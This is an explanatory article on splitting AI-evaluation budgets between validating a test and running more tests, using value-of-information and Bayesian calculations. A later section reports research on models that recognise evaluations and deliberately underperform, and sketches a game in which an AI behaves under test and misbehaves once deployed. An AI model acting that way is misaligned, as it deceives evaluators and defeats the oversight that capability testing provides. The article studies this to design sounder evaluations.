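# Validating an AI evaluation or running more evaluations: how to decide where the testing budget goes

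## What validating an AI evaluation means

An AI evaluation tests whether an AI model has a certain capability, such as breaking into computer networks, or a certain behaviour, such as lying to its users. It consists of a fixed set of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them and a rule for scoring the results. Companies evaluate their own models before release, and outside organisations evaluate them too. The results can affect how a developer releases a model. If a model proves very capable at hacking or biology, its developer may make it decline certain requests from the general public, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If a model does things that nobody assigned to it, its developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

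Validating an AI evaluation means measuring how often it gives a wrong result, and in which direction. For many evaluations, nobody has measured this error rate. Validation takes money, computing and expert time that could go to more testing instead, so anyone planning an evaluation programme has to decide how to split the budget between the two.

### One negative result, two explanations

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new model can find and exploit security flaws in software without human help. Its evaluators assemble 100 programs, each with a hidden flaw, let the model attack them, and count an attack as a success if a script confirms the model got in. They agree beforehand that 45 or more successes will mean the model has the capability. In one run, meaning one application of the evaluation to one model, the model succeeds on 38 programs, so the result is negative.

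When a model fails a test, it may be unable to do the work, or the test may have failed to show that it can. The scoring script may have rejected attacks that worked, or the evaluators may have given the model poor tools or stopped it too early. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow task) and effort that evaluators use to make a model show what it can do, and weak elicitation is a worry with any negative result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied one part of it, the cap on how much computation a model may use before it has to stop. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the institute published results in March 2026 suggesting that modest caps understate what models can do on cyber tasks, and that it now thinks the same caps may miss substantial gains.

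Two rates describe a test's mistakes. The false negative rate is the share of models with the capability that the test misses, and the false positive rate is the share of models without the capability that the test flags as having it. Sensitivity is one minus the false negative rate, so a test with 90% sensitivity misses one capable model in ten. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either rate. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) illustrates this with an algorithm that screens for a rare disease. Similarly, if five models in a hundred have a dangerous capability, a test that always gives a negative result is 95% accurate but detects none of them.

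How far the laboratory can trust its negative result depends heavily on the test's sensitivity, which can't be read from the score sheet. Suppose the evaluators tested 100 models that they knew as much about beforehand as they did about this one, and 20 of them had the capability. With a false positive rate of 5%, 76 of the 80 incapable models would test negative. If the sensitivity were 90%, the test would miss 2 of the 20 capable models, and 2 of the 78 negative results would be wrong. If the sensitivity were 30%, the test would miss 14, and 14 of the 90 negative results would be wrong, or about one in six.

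A test is uncharacterized if nobody has measured its error rates. A laboratory that relies on such a test has only its trust in the test to go on, meaning the probability, before any further checks, that the test works as intended.

### Errors that repetition removes and errors that it does not

If the laboratory ran its evaluation again, the model would probably score something other than 38. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a long attack on a program involves many such choices. The resulting random error differs from run to run and averages out with repetition. Shared error affects every run of the test. For example, a script that rejects valid attacks on a certain program will reject them in every run.

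Suppose the model really does have the capability and succeeds on each program half the time, so its true score is 50 and the correct verdict is positive. In a sound version of the test, all 100 programs work. In a faulty version, the script rejects every attack on 20 of them, so the model's average score falls to 40. In both versions, the score of a single run typically differs from its average by about 5 points. Averaging four runs halves that spread, and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter. With the threshold at 45, the laboratory's chance of reaching the correct verdict is as follows.

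| Runs averaged | Sound test | Test with 20 faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 16% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.5% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

More runs are worth paying for with the sound test. With the faulty one, a single run may land on the right side of the threshold by luck, but each further run makes that less likely. The laboratory ends up with a precise estimate of the wrong number, and the narrow margin of error makes it look trustworthy.

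Shared errors can also inflate a model's score. τ-bench is a benchmark (a public, standard evaluation) of customer-service tasks. In its original version, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Repeating the test would not have changed that figure, because the agent behaves the same way every time. Audits of well-known coding and mathematics benchmarks have also found faulty tasks.

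Jo and Wilson put the distinction into a formula. Most evaluations implicitly follow what psychologists call classical test theory, in which a score is the true score plus a random error that is zero on average. Under that assumption the average of many repeated scores settles on the truth. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems break the assumption, because superficial things push their performance up or down in a systematic way, and they propose something closer to this:

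score on a task = true ability on the task + shift from the wording + shift from the settings + shift from the context + random error

The settings include, for instance, how much randomness evaluators allow in the model's choice of words, and the context includes the standing instructions given before the task. If evaluators keep all of these fixed and repeat the run, the last term shrinks towards zero, but the shifts don't change.

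The line between random and shared error therefore depends partly on how evaluators design the test. A benchmark usually words each question only one way, so any effect of that wording on the model is a shared error. An evaluator who writes ten wordings and rotates them turns much of that error into random error, which averages out if the effects of the different wordings cancel, as Jo and Wilson have to assume. Rotating wordings does not fix errors caused by a faulty script.

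Measurement specialists call a test reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated, and valid if the answer is right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. The chapter treats reliability as a precondition of validity, since a test that gives a different result every time cannot be measuring anything about the model. That is fair for a single reading, but evaluators can correct for random fluctuation by taking many readings. To find a constant two-degree error, they need to check the thermometer against a second one they have reason to trust, or against a known temperature, such as that of boiling water.

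Validity also depends on whether results apply outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the test's specific settings. A laboratory may learn little about attacks on a real company's network even from an evaluation with no flaws in its tasks or script.

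### Buying more testing or buying a check

The laboratory has a negative result and some money left. It could spend the money on more testing, either by running the same evaluation again or by running another that nobody has validated either. Or it could validate the evaluation it already has. More testing would add evidence about the model, while validation would add evidence about how to interpret every run of the evaluation, including the one already done.

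Evaluators have four main ways of checking a test.

- They can run it on known-capability models, for which they have established by other means whether the capability is there, and see whether the test gives the right verdict; a run made for this purpose is a control run.
- They can audit the tasks and the grading by hand, looking for impossible tasks, wrong answer keys and scoring rules that let failures through.
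- Where a judge does the scoring (a judge is a language model that grades another model's outputs), they can have trusted people grade some of the same outputs and use this calibration set to measure the judge's error rates.
- They can hold a proficiency-style check, in which several evaluators test the same model or sample and compare their results with each other or with a known answer.

### What a piece of information is worth

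To compare a further run with a check, the laboratory needs a common measure. One such measure from decision theory is the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before deciding. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer made it a practical tool of decision analysis in the 1960s, and it is still used in much the same form. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as the amount by which it could reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally.

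Most importantly for a testing budget, information is valuable only if some possible result would change the decision. If a laboratory has already decided to put strict safeguards on its model whatever the tests show, another run may be interesting or help with the next model, but it has no value for this decision. If the laboratory will release the model without safeguards unless something changes its mind, the value of another run depends on how likely it is to come out positive, how likely the laboratory is to act on a positive result, and how much harm acting would prevent. A sixth run after five negative ones often wouldn't change the decision, because the laboratory would attribute a single positive result to chance.

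*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to name the decisions that depend on an evaluation before they build it. In its example, an organisation is deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy, and one of the first questions is whether the evaluation's output will be the sole basis for that decision.

Decision analysts distinguish two quantities. The value of perfect information is the improvement from learning the truth outright. The value of sample information is the improvement from seeing the result of an actual, fallible test. Write U(a, s) for how well things turn out if the laboratory takes action a (release or withhold) and the truth is s (capable or not). Then:

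- value of perfect information = the average, over all possible truths s, of the best U(a, s) available once s is known, minus the best average U(a, s) available now;
- value of sample information = the average, over all possible test results, of the best expected U(a, s) given that result, minus the same best average U(a, s) available now.

No test can be worth more than knowing the truth, so the value of perfect information is an upper limit on what any test is worth. It is easier to calculate than the value of an imperfect test because it doesn't require error rates. If a proposed evaluation costs more than this limit, the laboratory can turn it down without knowing how good it is.

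Calculating the value of sample information requires the test's error rates, and a laboratory that hasn't characterized its test has to guess them. The definition also assumes that the decision-maker uses the result optimally, in which case free information can never hurt because the decision-maker can ignore it. A laboratory breaks this assumption if it treats a negative result from a test that detects almost nothing as though the test had 90% sensitivity. It may then release a model that it would have held back without the test.

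The values of separate pieces of information don't simply add up, either. Two runs that share a faulty script are worth less together than two runs with independent faults would be. A test and a check on it, by contrast, can be worth more together than separately. Suppose the laboratory trusts a test so little that neither result would change its decision. The test alone is then worth nothing, and so is the check alone, because there is no result for it to interpret. If the laboratory does both, it may have a result that it is prepared to act on. If it valued each separately, it would do neither.

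### What testing costs

The choice between validating an evaluation and running more of them would matter little if testing were nearly free, as it is for some evaluations. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a project that runs many agents (models that act over many steps, using tools) through a common set of benchmarks. The cheapest benchmark, a set of scientific tasks, averaged 13 dollars per evaluation, but the project's team skipped one model on a web-navigation benchmark because they expected a bill of about 20,000 dollars. The cost depends as much on the model as on the benchmark. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific agents working on earth systems and natural hazards, the evaluated runs cost 3,271.57 dollars for Claude Fable 5, 2,501.58 dollars for GPT-5.6 Sol, and less than 45 dollars for each of the two cheapest models.

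Those figures are for one pass, and random error is a reason to run several. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once, and Hugging Face estimates that eight runs would cost roughly $320,000. A single evaluation on PaperBench, where the agent has to replicate twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500, so eight would cost over $75,000. Evaluators have shrunk older question-and-answer benchmarks a hundredfold or more while preserving the ranking of the models, but the best reduction for agent benchmarks is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

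Evaluation remains expensive even though models are getting cheaper to run. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. But evaluators mostly want to test the newest models, which do better the more computation they spend. He estimates that thorough, timely evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) likewise finds that the overall cost of benchmarking is rising even as the cost of running a model falls. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. At PaperBench prices, $5 million would pay for a little over 500 evaluations, not counting salaries.

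A control run on a model of similar price costs the same as any other run. If a run costs 13 dollars, the laboratory can afford both a control run and another evaluation, and is limited instead by the time of the people who audit tasks and grade outputs by hand. When the price is 9,500 dollars, a control run means one fewer evaluation of the model the laboratory is worried about. By April 2026, according to Hugging Face, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard project had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. By analysing agents' logs, the project had already found leaked data in one of its own τ-bench set-ups, which it withdrew, and faults in the test environment that affected roughly 40% of runs on two other benchmarks.

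## How to calculate what another run and a validation check are worth

A laboratory can usually find out in advance what a run costs, but it has to calculate what the run is worth. The calculation has five steps and also works for a validation check.

1. State the decision and what each way of getting it wrong would cost.
2. Estimate the probability that the model has the capability before any testing (the prior probability).
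3. Set out beliefs about the test: how often it gives a positive result on capable and on safe models if it works, how often if it doesn't, and how likely it is to work.
4. List every result that each purchase could produce. For each result, update the probability of the capability and pick the action with the lower expected loss.
5. Average the loss over all the results, weighting each by its chance. A purchase is worth the amount by which it lowers this average.

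The following example uses invented numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

### The decision, the prior and the test

A laboratory must either release a model without restrictions or restrict it, for instance by making it decline requests in a dangerous field. Releasing a model that has the dangerous capability results in a loss of 100, restricting a safe model results in a loss of 10, and a correct decision results in no loss. If the probability that the model has the capability is p, the expected loss is 100p for releasing it and 10(1 − p) for restricting it. These are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9.1%, so the laboratory should restrict the model above that probability and release it below.

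Much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people outside the company, so a laboratory that counts only its own losses will set its threshold too high. A related problem arises when engineers use sensors to monitor bridges and buildings. In *Quantifying the benefit of structural health monitoring*, Verzobio, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) argue that information can even have a negative value when two different people take part in the decision.

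The prior probability that the model has the capability is 20%. Without testing, releasing the model has an expected loss of 20 and restricting it has an expected loss of 8, so the laboratory would restrict it. Perfect information about the model would therefore be worth 8, which is the most that any testing could be worth.

The test is either sound or broken. A sound test gives a positive result on 90% of capable models and 10% of safe ones. A broken test gives a positive result 10% of the time on any model, perhaps because its script rejects real successes and occasionally accepts a failed attempt. The laboratory believes there is a 50% chance that the test is sound. Repeated runs share any fault in the test and otherwise differ only by random error.

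### Why more negative results don't help

Suppose the laboratory runs the test once and the result is negative. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the capability by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is capable divided by its probability if the model is safe. The prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A capable model tests negative 10% of the time on a sound test and 90% of the time on a broken one, which averages to 50%. A safe model tests negative 90% of the time on either. The likelihood ratio is therefore 50/90, and the odds fall to 0.139, a probability of 12.2%. That is still above 9.1%, so the laboratory restricts the model, as it would have without the test.

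More negative results barely move the number.

| Negative results in a row | Probability of the capability | Probability that the test is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 11.2% | 44.5% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 44.4% |

Many negative results nearly rule out a capable model on a sound test, but they don't help distinguish a safe model from a capable model on a broken test, because both test negative 90% of the time. The starting probabilities were 80% for a safe model and 10% for a capable model on a broken test. Negative results don't change that 8 to 1 ratio, so the probability that the model is capable never falls below 1/9, or 11.1%.

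The general rule follows in a few lines. Let t be the trust and x any sequence of results, and suppose that a broken test behaves on every model as a sound test behaves on a safe one. Write B(x) for the probability of x in that case. Then:

- probability of x if the model is safe = B(x)
- probability of x if the model is capable = t × (probability of x from a capable model on a sound test) + (1 − t) × B(x)
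- likelihood ratio = (1 − t) + t × (probability of x from a capable model on a sound test) / B(x)

The last term can't be negative, so the likelihood ratio is at least 1 − t, where t is the trust in the test. More runs therefore can't push the odds below (1 − t) times the prior odds. In the example this floor is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and releasing the model requires odds below 0.1. The floor applies whether the results are mixed or all negative, so no results from this test could lead the laboratory to release the model, and more runs have no value.

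This result is much worse than the one the usual formula gives. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. A red-teaming campaign is an organised attempt to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, Kaur calculates that one failed campaign carries 3.17 bits of evidence for safety and five carry 15.85. Both figures depend on the two success rates being right. If the laboratory thinks there is an even chance that its campaigns don't work at all, any number of failed campaigns can at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe, which is one bit. If it is 99% sure that they work, the limit is 6.6 bits.

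Software engineers face the same problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model an assessor who watches a safety-critical system, such as one in a nuclear plant, operate without failure but doubts that the trials are independent. They find that if the assessor's confidence in the system before testing is below a certain level, testing is futile and a long record without failures eventually lowers that confidence.

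More negative results can lower confidence in the laboratory's case too. Suppose that a broken test always gives a negative result, for instance because the model's tools crash at the start of every task. The probability of the capability is 12.6% after one negative and 12.2% after two, but it then climbs back toward the original 20%, reaching 15.6% after ten and 18.2% after twenty. A sound test would probably have produced a false positive by then, so getting only negatives suggests that the test is broken.

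*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives several such cases. In one, a laboratory tests a Roman pot for a trace element found in British clay, using a test that is wrong 30% of the time. One pot in a hundred comes from a maker who added the element deliberately, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive results in a row, then falls towards 50%. In another, witnesses pick a suspect out of a police line-up. If 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty.

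The floor depends on the broken test being entirely uninformative. If a broken test gave a positive result on 20% of capable models and 10% of safe ones, each negative would still be slight evidence of safety. Three negatives in a row would bring the probability down to 8.1%, and the laboratory would release the model. Three runs would then be worth 0.70.

### What a control run adds

Instead of repeating the test on the new model, the laboratory could first make a control run on a capable model. A sound test gives a positive result on that model 90% of the time, and a broken test 10% of the time. Trust in the test therefore rises from 50% to 90% if the control run is positive and falls to 10% if it is negative. The laboratory then runs the test once on the new model (the real run). Together, the two runs have four possible outcomes.

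| Control run | Real run | Chance | Probability of the capability | Better action | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | 37.8% | 4.8% | Release | 1.8 |
| Positive | Positive | 12.2% | 67.2% | Restrict | 0.4 |
| Negative | Negative | 44.2% | 18.6% | Restrict | 3.6 |
| Negative | Positive | 5.8% | 31.0% | Restrict | 0.4 |

Together, the two runs reduce the expected loss from 8 to 6.2, so they are worth 1.8. Neither is worth anything alone, because the real run can bring the probability below 12.2% only when combined with the control run. All of the gain comes from the first row, where the laboratory releases a model it would otherwise have restricted.

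If the laboratory learned for certain whether the test was sound and then made one real run, the expected loss would be 2.8 with a sound test and 8 with a broken one, or 5.4 on average. Further control runs could therefore add at most 0.8 to the value of the first. Deciding how many to make requires a separate calculation.

Most laboratories in this position will already have a negative result. For them, a second real run is worth zero and a control run is worth 2.2, which is the 1.8 above divided by the 82% chance that the first result is negative.

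Whether the runs are worth buying depends on how much money a unit of loss represents. If a unit is $10,000, the pair of runs is worth $18,000. At $9,500 a run, the price of a PaperBench evaluation, two runs would cost $19,000. But the laboratory can make the control run first and skip the real one if the control fails, since the real run could not then change its decision. The control fails half the time, so the average cost is $14,250, which is less than the pair is worth. A unit of $10,000 puts the cost of releasing a dangerous model at only $1 million, however. With a unit of $1 million, the pair would be worth $1.8 million, and time and staff would limit the laboratory long before the price of the runs did.

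This calculation leaves out the benefit of learning from a failed control run that the test probably needs repair. If the laboratory could always repair the test after a failed control and be sure that the repair worked, the expected loss would fall to 3.6, not counting the cost of the repair.

Researchers in other fields already estimate the value of validation in this way. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, calculate the expected benefit of a validation study of a given size for models that predict patients' risks. *Value of information methods for assessing a new diagnostic test* uses the same approach to find the best sample size for further studies of a test. The case study in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) uses a model for heart-attack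 patients and a treatment threshold of 2%. Across all heart attacks in the United States, the expected loss from the remaining uncertainty about the model is equivalent to 400 missed true positives a year, or 19,600 extra false positives. The second figure is 49 times the first because a 2% threshold implies that one missed case is as bad as 49 false alarms. The threshold of 1/11 in the laboratory's example implies that one missed case is as bad as 10 false alarms.

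The closest match comes from engineering. *The value of monitoring a structural health monitoring system* (Giordano, Quqa and Limongelli, 2023) calculates the extra value of a tool that checks the sensors, and demonstrates the method on a real bridge. According to the paper, earlier work on the value of sensors assumed that they were working.

### When a second run is the better purchase

Suppose instead that the laboratory has good reason to put its trust in the test at 99%. One negative result then leaves a 2.9% probability of the capability, so the laboratory releases after a negative and restricts after a positive. The expected loss is 2.96. A second real run cuts it to 1.88, so that run is worth 1.08. The second run changes the decision only if the first was negative and the second is positive, which returns the probability to 20% and stops a release.

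A control run is worth nothing here. If it came back negative, trust would fall from 99% to about 92%, which is still high enough for the laboratory to act on the real run as before. The laboratory would probably, and rightly, attribute the failed control to chance.

Repeating the evaluation can change the decision only if trust in it is above 60%. To release, the laboratory needs the odds of the capability to fall below 0.1. At trust t, repetition can't push them below (1 − t) × 0.25, which equals 0.1 when t = 0.6. Just above 60% trust, a few negatives in a row are enough to change the decision. Two are enough from about 61%, and one is enough from 67.5%.

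Kaur gives the formula behind the 0.1 for any set of losses. If a missed danger costs L times as much as an unnecessary restriction and the prior odds are O, the evidence must multiply the odds by 1/(L × O) or less before release makes sense. Combined with the floor, this means that repetition can justify a release only if

trust > 1 − 1/(L × O)

In the example, L is 10 and O is 0.25, which gives 60%. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model were 1,000 instead of 100, the laboratory would need more than 96% trust. With even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100, one of Kaur's cases, it would need more than 99%. As the possible harm grows, an unvalidated test can do less to justify releasing a model, however many times the laboratory runs it.

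Repeating the evaluation starts to have value at the 60% point, but a control run may still be a better use of the budget. The table gives the expected loss at several levels of trust. Without any testing, the expected loss is 8.00.

| Trust | One real run | Two real runs | One control run and one real run | Unlimited real runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 50% | 8.00 | 8.00 | 6.20 | 8.00 |
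| 65% | 8.00 | 7.32 | 5.34 | 7.00 |
| 80% | 6.00 | 4.92 | 4.47 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 4.40 | 3.32 | 3.90 | 2.00 |
| 99% | 2.96 | 1.88 | 2.96 | 0.20 |

If the laboratory can afford two runs, it should make one a control run when its trust in the test is between about 19% and 84%, and make both real when its trust is higher. Below 19%, the test would be too doubtful to act on even after a positive control run. A negative control run wouldn't change the decision if trust were above 95%.

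The last column shows the most that repeated runs can achieve. Even unlimited runs on a capable model miss the capability if the test is broken, and the expected loss from that is 20 × (1 − t). When trust in the test is below about 77%, one control run and one real run are better than any number of real runs alone.

To use these figures, the laboratory only needs to know roughly which range its trust falls in. If it can't say even that, it can borrow a method from software reliability called conservative Bayesian inference. As Salako and Zhao describe it, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates with the most pessimistic full set of beliefs consistent with them. A laboratory that can defend "at least 70%" and nothing more precise would calculate with 70%.

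The calculations so far assume a laboratory that restricts by default and wants evidence that would let it release. Suppose instead that the prior probability is 5% rather than 20%, with trust in the test back at 50%. Releasing without a test now has the lower expected loss, 5 against 9.5, so only a positive result would change the laboratory's decision. The floor doesn't apply to positive results, because a broken test rarely gives one. A positive result is therefore good evidence of the capability even from a test the laboratory half trusts. One real run is worth 1.55. A second real run then adds 0.41, whereas a control run adds less than 0.03. Before paying for validation, a laboratory should ask which result would change its decision and whether a broken test would often produce that result.

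### Why one result depends only on the average error rates

In the first calculation, the laboratory averaged 10% and 90% to get a 50% chance that a capable model tests negative. It used nothing else about its uncertainty, and this holds generally. Suppose the test's sensitivity s and false positive rate f are uncertain, and beliefs about them don't depend on whether the model is capable. Then the probability that a capable model tests positive is the average of s, weighted by how likely the laboratory thinks each value is, and the probability that a safe model tests positive is the average of f, weighted the same way. Bayes' rule uses only these two averages to interpret a result, so a single result means the same thing whether the laboratory knows the error rates exactly or knows only their averages.

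Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, makes the same point for events in general, using failures at nuclear plants as his example. The probability of a single event is the mean of the distribution that describes one's uncertainty about that probability. For n trials, the probabilities of the possible outcomes depend on the distribution's first n moments, which are the averages of the uncertain probability, its square and so on up to its nth power.

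The second moment explains the laboratory's mistake. Its test may be good or useless. After one negative result, it leaves the probability of the capability at 12.2%, the same as a test whose sensitivity is known to be exactly 50%, with the same 10% false positive rate and errors that are independent from run to run. But a capable model tests negative twice in a row 25% of the time on the test with known sensitivity and 41% of the time on the laboratory's test. Two negatives therefore lower the probability to 7.2% on the first test but only to 11.2% on the second. Two runs are worth 1.48 on the test with known sensitivity and nothing on the laboratory's.

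The forum post *Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability* illustrates this with two gambling boxes. One pays out double the stake 45% of the time. The other is equally likely to be a box that pays out 90% of the time or one that never pays. Both have a 45% chance of paying out on the first coin. The known box is a losing bet, but it is rational to put a few coins into the uncertain box. The first coin works like a control run, because an early payout would show that the box is the good one.

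Medical researchers describe the same effect as dependence between tests. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first. In the laboratory's example, a capable model has a 50% chance of a positive result on the first run, but only an 18% chance on the second if the first was negative. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives a cancer-screening example in which one test finds 90% of cancers and two would find 99% if repeats were independent. The review calls positive correlation the more plausible assumption and suggests trying a range of correlations when there are no data.

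How much a single result should shift the odds depends only on the average error rates, so estimating those rates more precisely is useful only if it could move the averages far enough to change the action, as the control run does, or if the laboratory will use the test repeatedly. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, give an example from forensic science. A juror hears an expert declare a match but knows nothing about how often the expert is right, except that the expert declares matches more often when the samples come from the same source. Averaging over all the possible rates gives a 2/3 probability of a declared match if the samples share a source and 1/3 if they don't, so the declaration only doubles the odds. If the expert then shows validation results with matches declared in 95% of same-source tests and 5% of different-source tests, the likelihood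 ratio climbs towards 19 as the number of tests grows.

The same reasoning applies to negative results. A laboratory with the juror's vague beliefs should halve its odds after a negative result, which lowers the probability from 20% to 11.1% and leaves the model restricted. If a large validation had established error rates of 5%, one negative result would lower the probability to 1.3%.

Uncertainty about an evaluation's error rates matters more when the evaluation is reused, because the same unknown error affects every result. *Checking individuals and sampling populations with imperfect tests* (2020) estimates what share of a population has a condition from the results of an imperfect test. Knowing the test's error rates exactly makes the estimate about five times more precise, while cutting the false positive rate to a fifth without knowing it any better has little effect. A laboratory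 that uses one evaluation on many models is in a similar position, and can spread the cost of a validation over all its decisions about those models.

### When the errors depend on the capability

Both the floor and the single-result theorem assume that the test is no more likely to be broken for a capable model than for a safe one. This can be false in several ways. A strong model may solve tasks in ways that the grading script doesn't recognise. It may need better tools or more computing power than the evaluators gave it, while a weak model would fail with any amount. Or it may recognise the test and deliberately underperform.

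In that case, the calculation depends on how much the laboratory would trust the test if the model were capable. Suppose overall trust is still 50%, made up of 55% if the model is safe and 30% if it is capable. The odds that the model is capable then cannot fall below 0.7 × 0.25, which is a probability of 14.9%. A laboratory that used the overall 50% would be too optimistic.

A control run is also worth less because it uses a different model from the one under test, often an older model or one that has no reason to hide anything. Suppose that a capable new model would hold back with probability h, in which case even a sound test would give a positive result only 10% of the time. After a positive control run, trust in the test on the new model is 90% × (1 − h). With h at 20%, the combined value of the control run and the real run falls from 1.8 to 0.36. At 25% or more it is zero, because the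 laboratory could no longer release the model after a negative result. Kaur makes the general point that a success rate measured on a reference model overstates the procedure's power against a model that behaves differently under test. Lund and Iyer make a similar point about forensic validation, where most reference cases differ in some way from the case at hand.

Models may hold back on evaluations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability evaluations after being told that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) treats a model's ability to detect tests as a threat to the validity of capability evaluations. Models can detect a test by recognising a well-known benchmark from their training data.

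But a model can recognise a test without acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites three relevant studies. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that larger models are better at recognising tests. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, and Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. None of these studies gives a laboratory a value of h for a particular model. The experiments with threatened restrictions show that h isn't always zero, but they were set up to elicit the behaviour.

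A strategic model would also make the error rates depend on how much testing the laboratory does. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sketches a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI and, if it behaves, deploys a second copy. Suppose the AI gains 1 if it misbehaves in deployment and nothing otherwise. If it can tell testing from deployment, it behaves in the test and misbehaves afterwards, so the test never catches it. If it can't, it has to use the same strategy in both, and does best by misbehaving half the time. It then passes the test and misbehaves in deployment with probability 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. With nine tests, it would do best to misbehave only 10% of the time, and its chance of success would fall to about 4%. More tests therefore help only if the AI can't recognise them, and a laboratory may not know whether it can. *A Calibrated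 Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

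## Repeating a test, adding a different test, or calibrating the first one

In the calculations so far, more testing has meant running the same evaluation again. A laboratory can also run a different evaluation of the same capability, with its own tasks and scoring script. This seems like a better use of the budget, because two different evaluations are less likely to share a fault than two runs of the same one. The general idea is known in philosophy of science as the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence. The thesis has exceptions, which depend on how a faulty test behaves.

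### An instrument that may be guessing

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, work out how far results from a doubtful instrument can support a hypothesis. In the laboratory's case, the hypothesis is that the model could carry out a serious cyberattack. The testable consequence is that it can break into programs like those in the evaluation. The instrument is the evaluation, and its report is positive or negative. The calculation needs five numbers:

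- h, the prior probability of the hypothesis;
- p, the probability that the consequence holds if the hypothesis is true;
- q, the lower probability that it holds if the hypothesis is false;
- r, the prior probability that the instrument is reliable, which is the laboratory's trust;
- a, the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report.

A reliable instrument always reports correctly. An unreliable one is a randomizer, which gives a positive report with probability a whether or not the consequence holds, as if it tossed a weighted coin. After one positive report, the probability of the hypothesis is

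h(pr + a(1 − r)) / [h(pr + a(1 − r)) + (1 − h)(qr + a(1 − r))]

If h, r and a are all 1/2, p is 3/4 and q is 1/4, one positive report raises the probability from 50% to 62.5%.

Now suppose a second positive report arrives. It could come from the same instrument or from an independent one with the same r and a. Bovens and Hartmann prove that two instruments support the hypothesis more strongly than one if and only if

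(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1/2

Independence is a reason to use two instruments, because both would have to give false positives if the hypothesis is false. But repeating a test on one instrument also checks that instrument. A randomizer that seldom gives positives would seldom give two in a row, so a second positive raises the laboratory's trust in the instrument. This gain is largest when the randomizer's rate of positives, a, is low and the laboratory's initial trust is low.

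For example, suppose the prior probability of the capability is 20%, trust is 30%, *a* is 10%, and there is no gap between the hypothesis and its consequence. One positive report raises the probability to 57%. A second raises it to 92% if it comes from the same evaluation and to 87% if it comes from a different one. At 50% trust, a second report from a different evaluation raises the probability slightly more, to 96.8% compared with 96.2% for the same evaluation.

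This result applies to positive reports. A laboratory that restricts by default hopes for negative ones, which a randomizer gives with probability 1 − a. Swapping the two kinds of report changes the condition for preferring two instruments to a(1 − r) < 1/2, which always holds if a is below a half. People usually doubt a negative result because the test may detect very little, which means that a is low. A laboratory with that worry gets more reassurance from a different evaluation than from a repeat, however much it trusts the first.

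### Faults that repeat exactly

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to Bovens and Hartmann's assumption that unreliable instruments give random results, since scientific instruments rarely fail that way. Suppose an economist supports a claim about French unemployment with a correlation across several countries. If she computes it twice from the same data, she gets the same number twice, whether or not it is good evidence for the claim. On Bovens and Hartmann's assumption, an unreliable calculation could come out differently the second time, so the match would count as evidence that the calculation is reliable.

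Claveau's other example is the OPERA experiment, in which physicists measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. He argues that an identical rerun with the same result would not have interested other scientists, because they already suspected a constant bias. A defect in the detector turned out to have caused the result.

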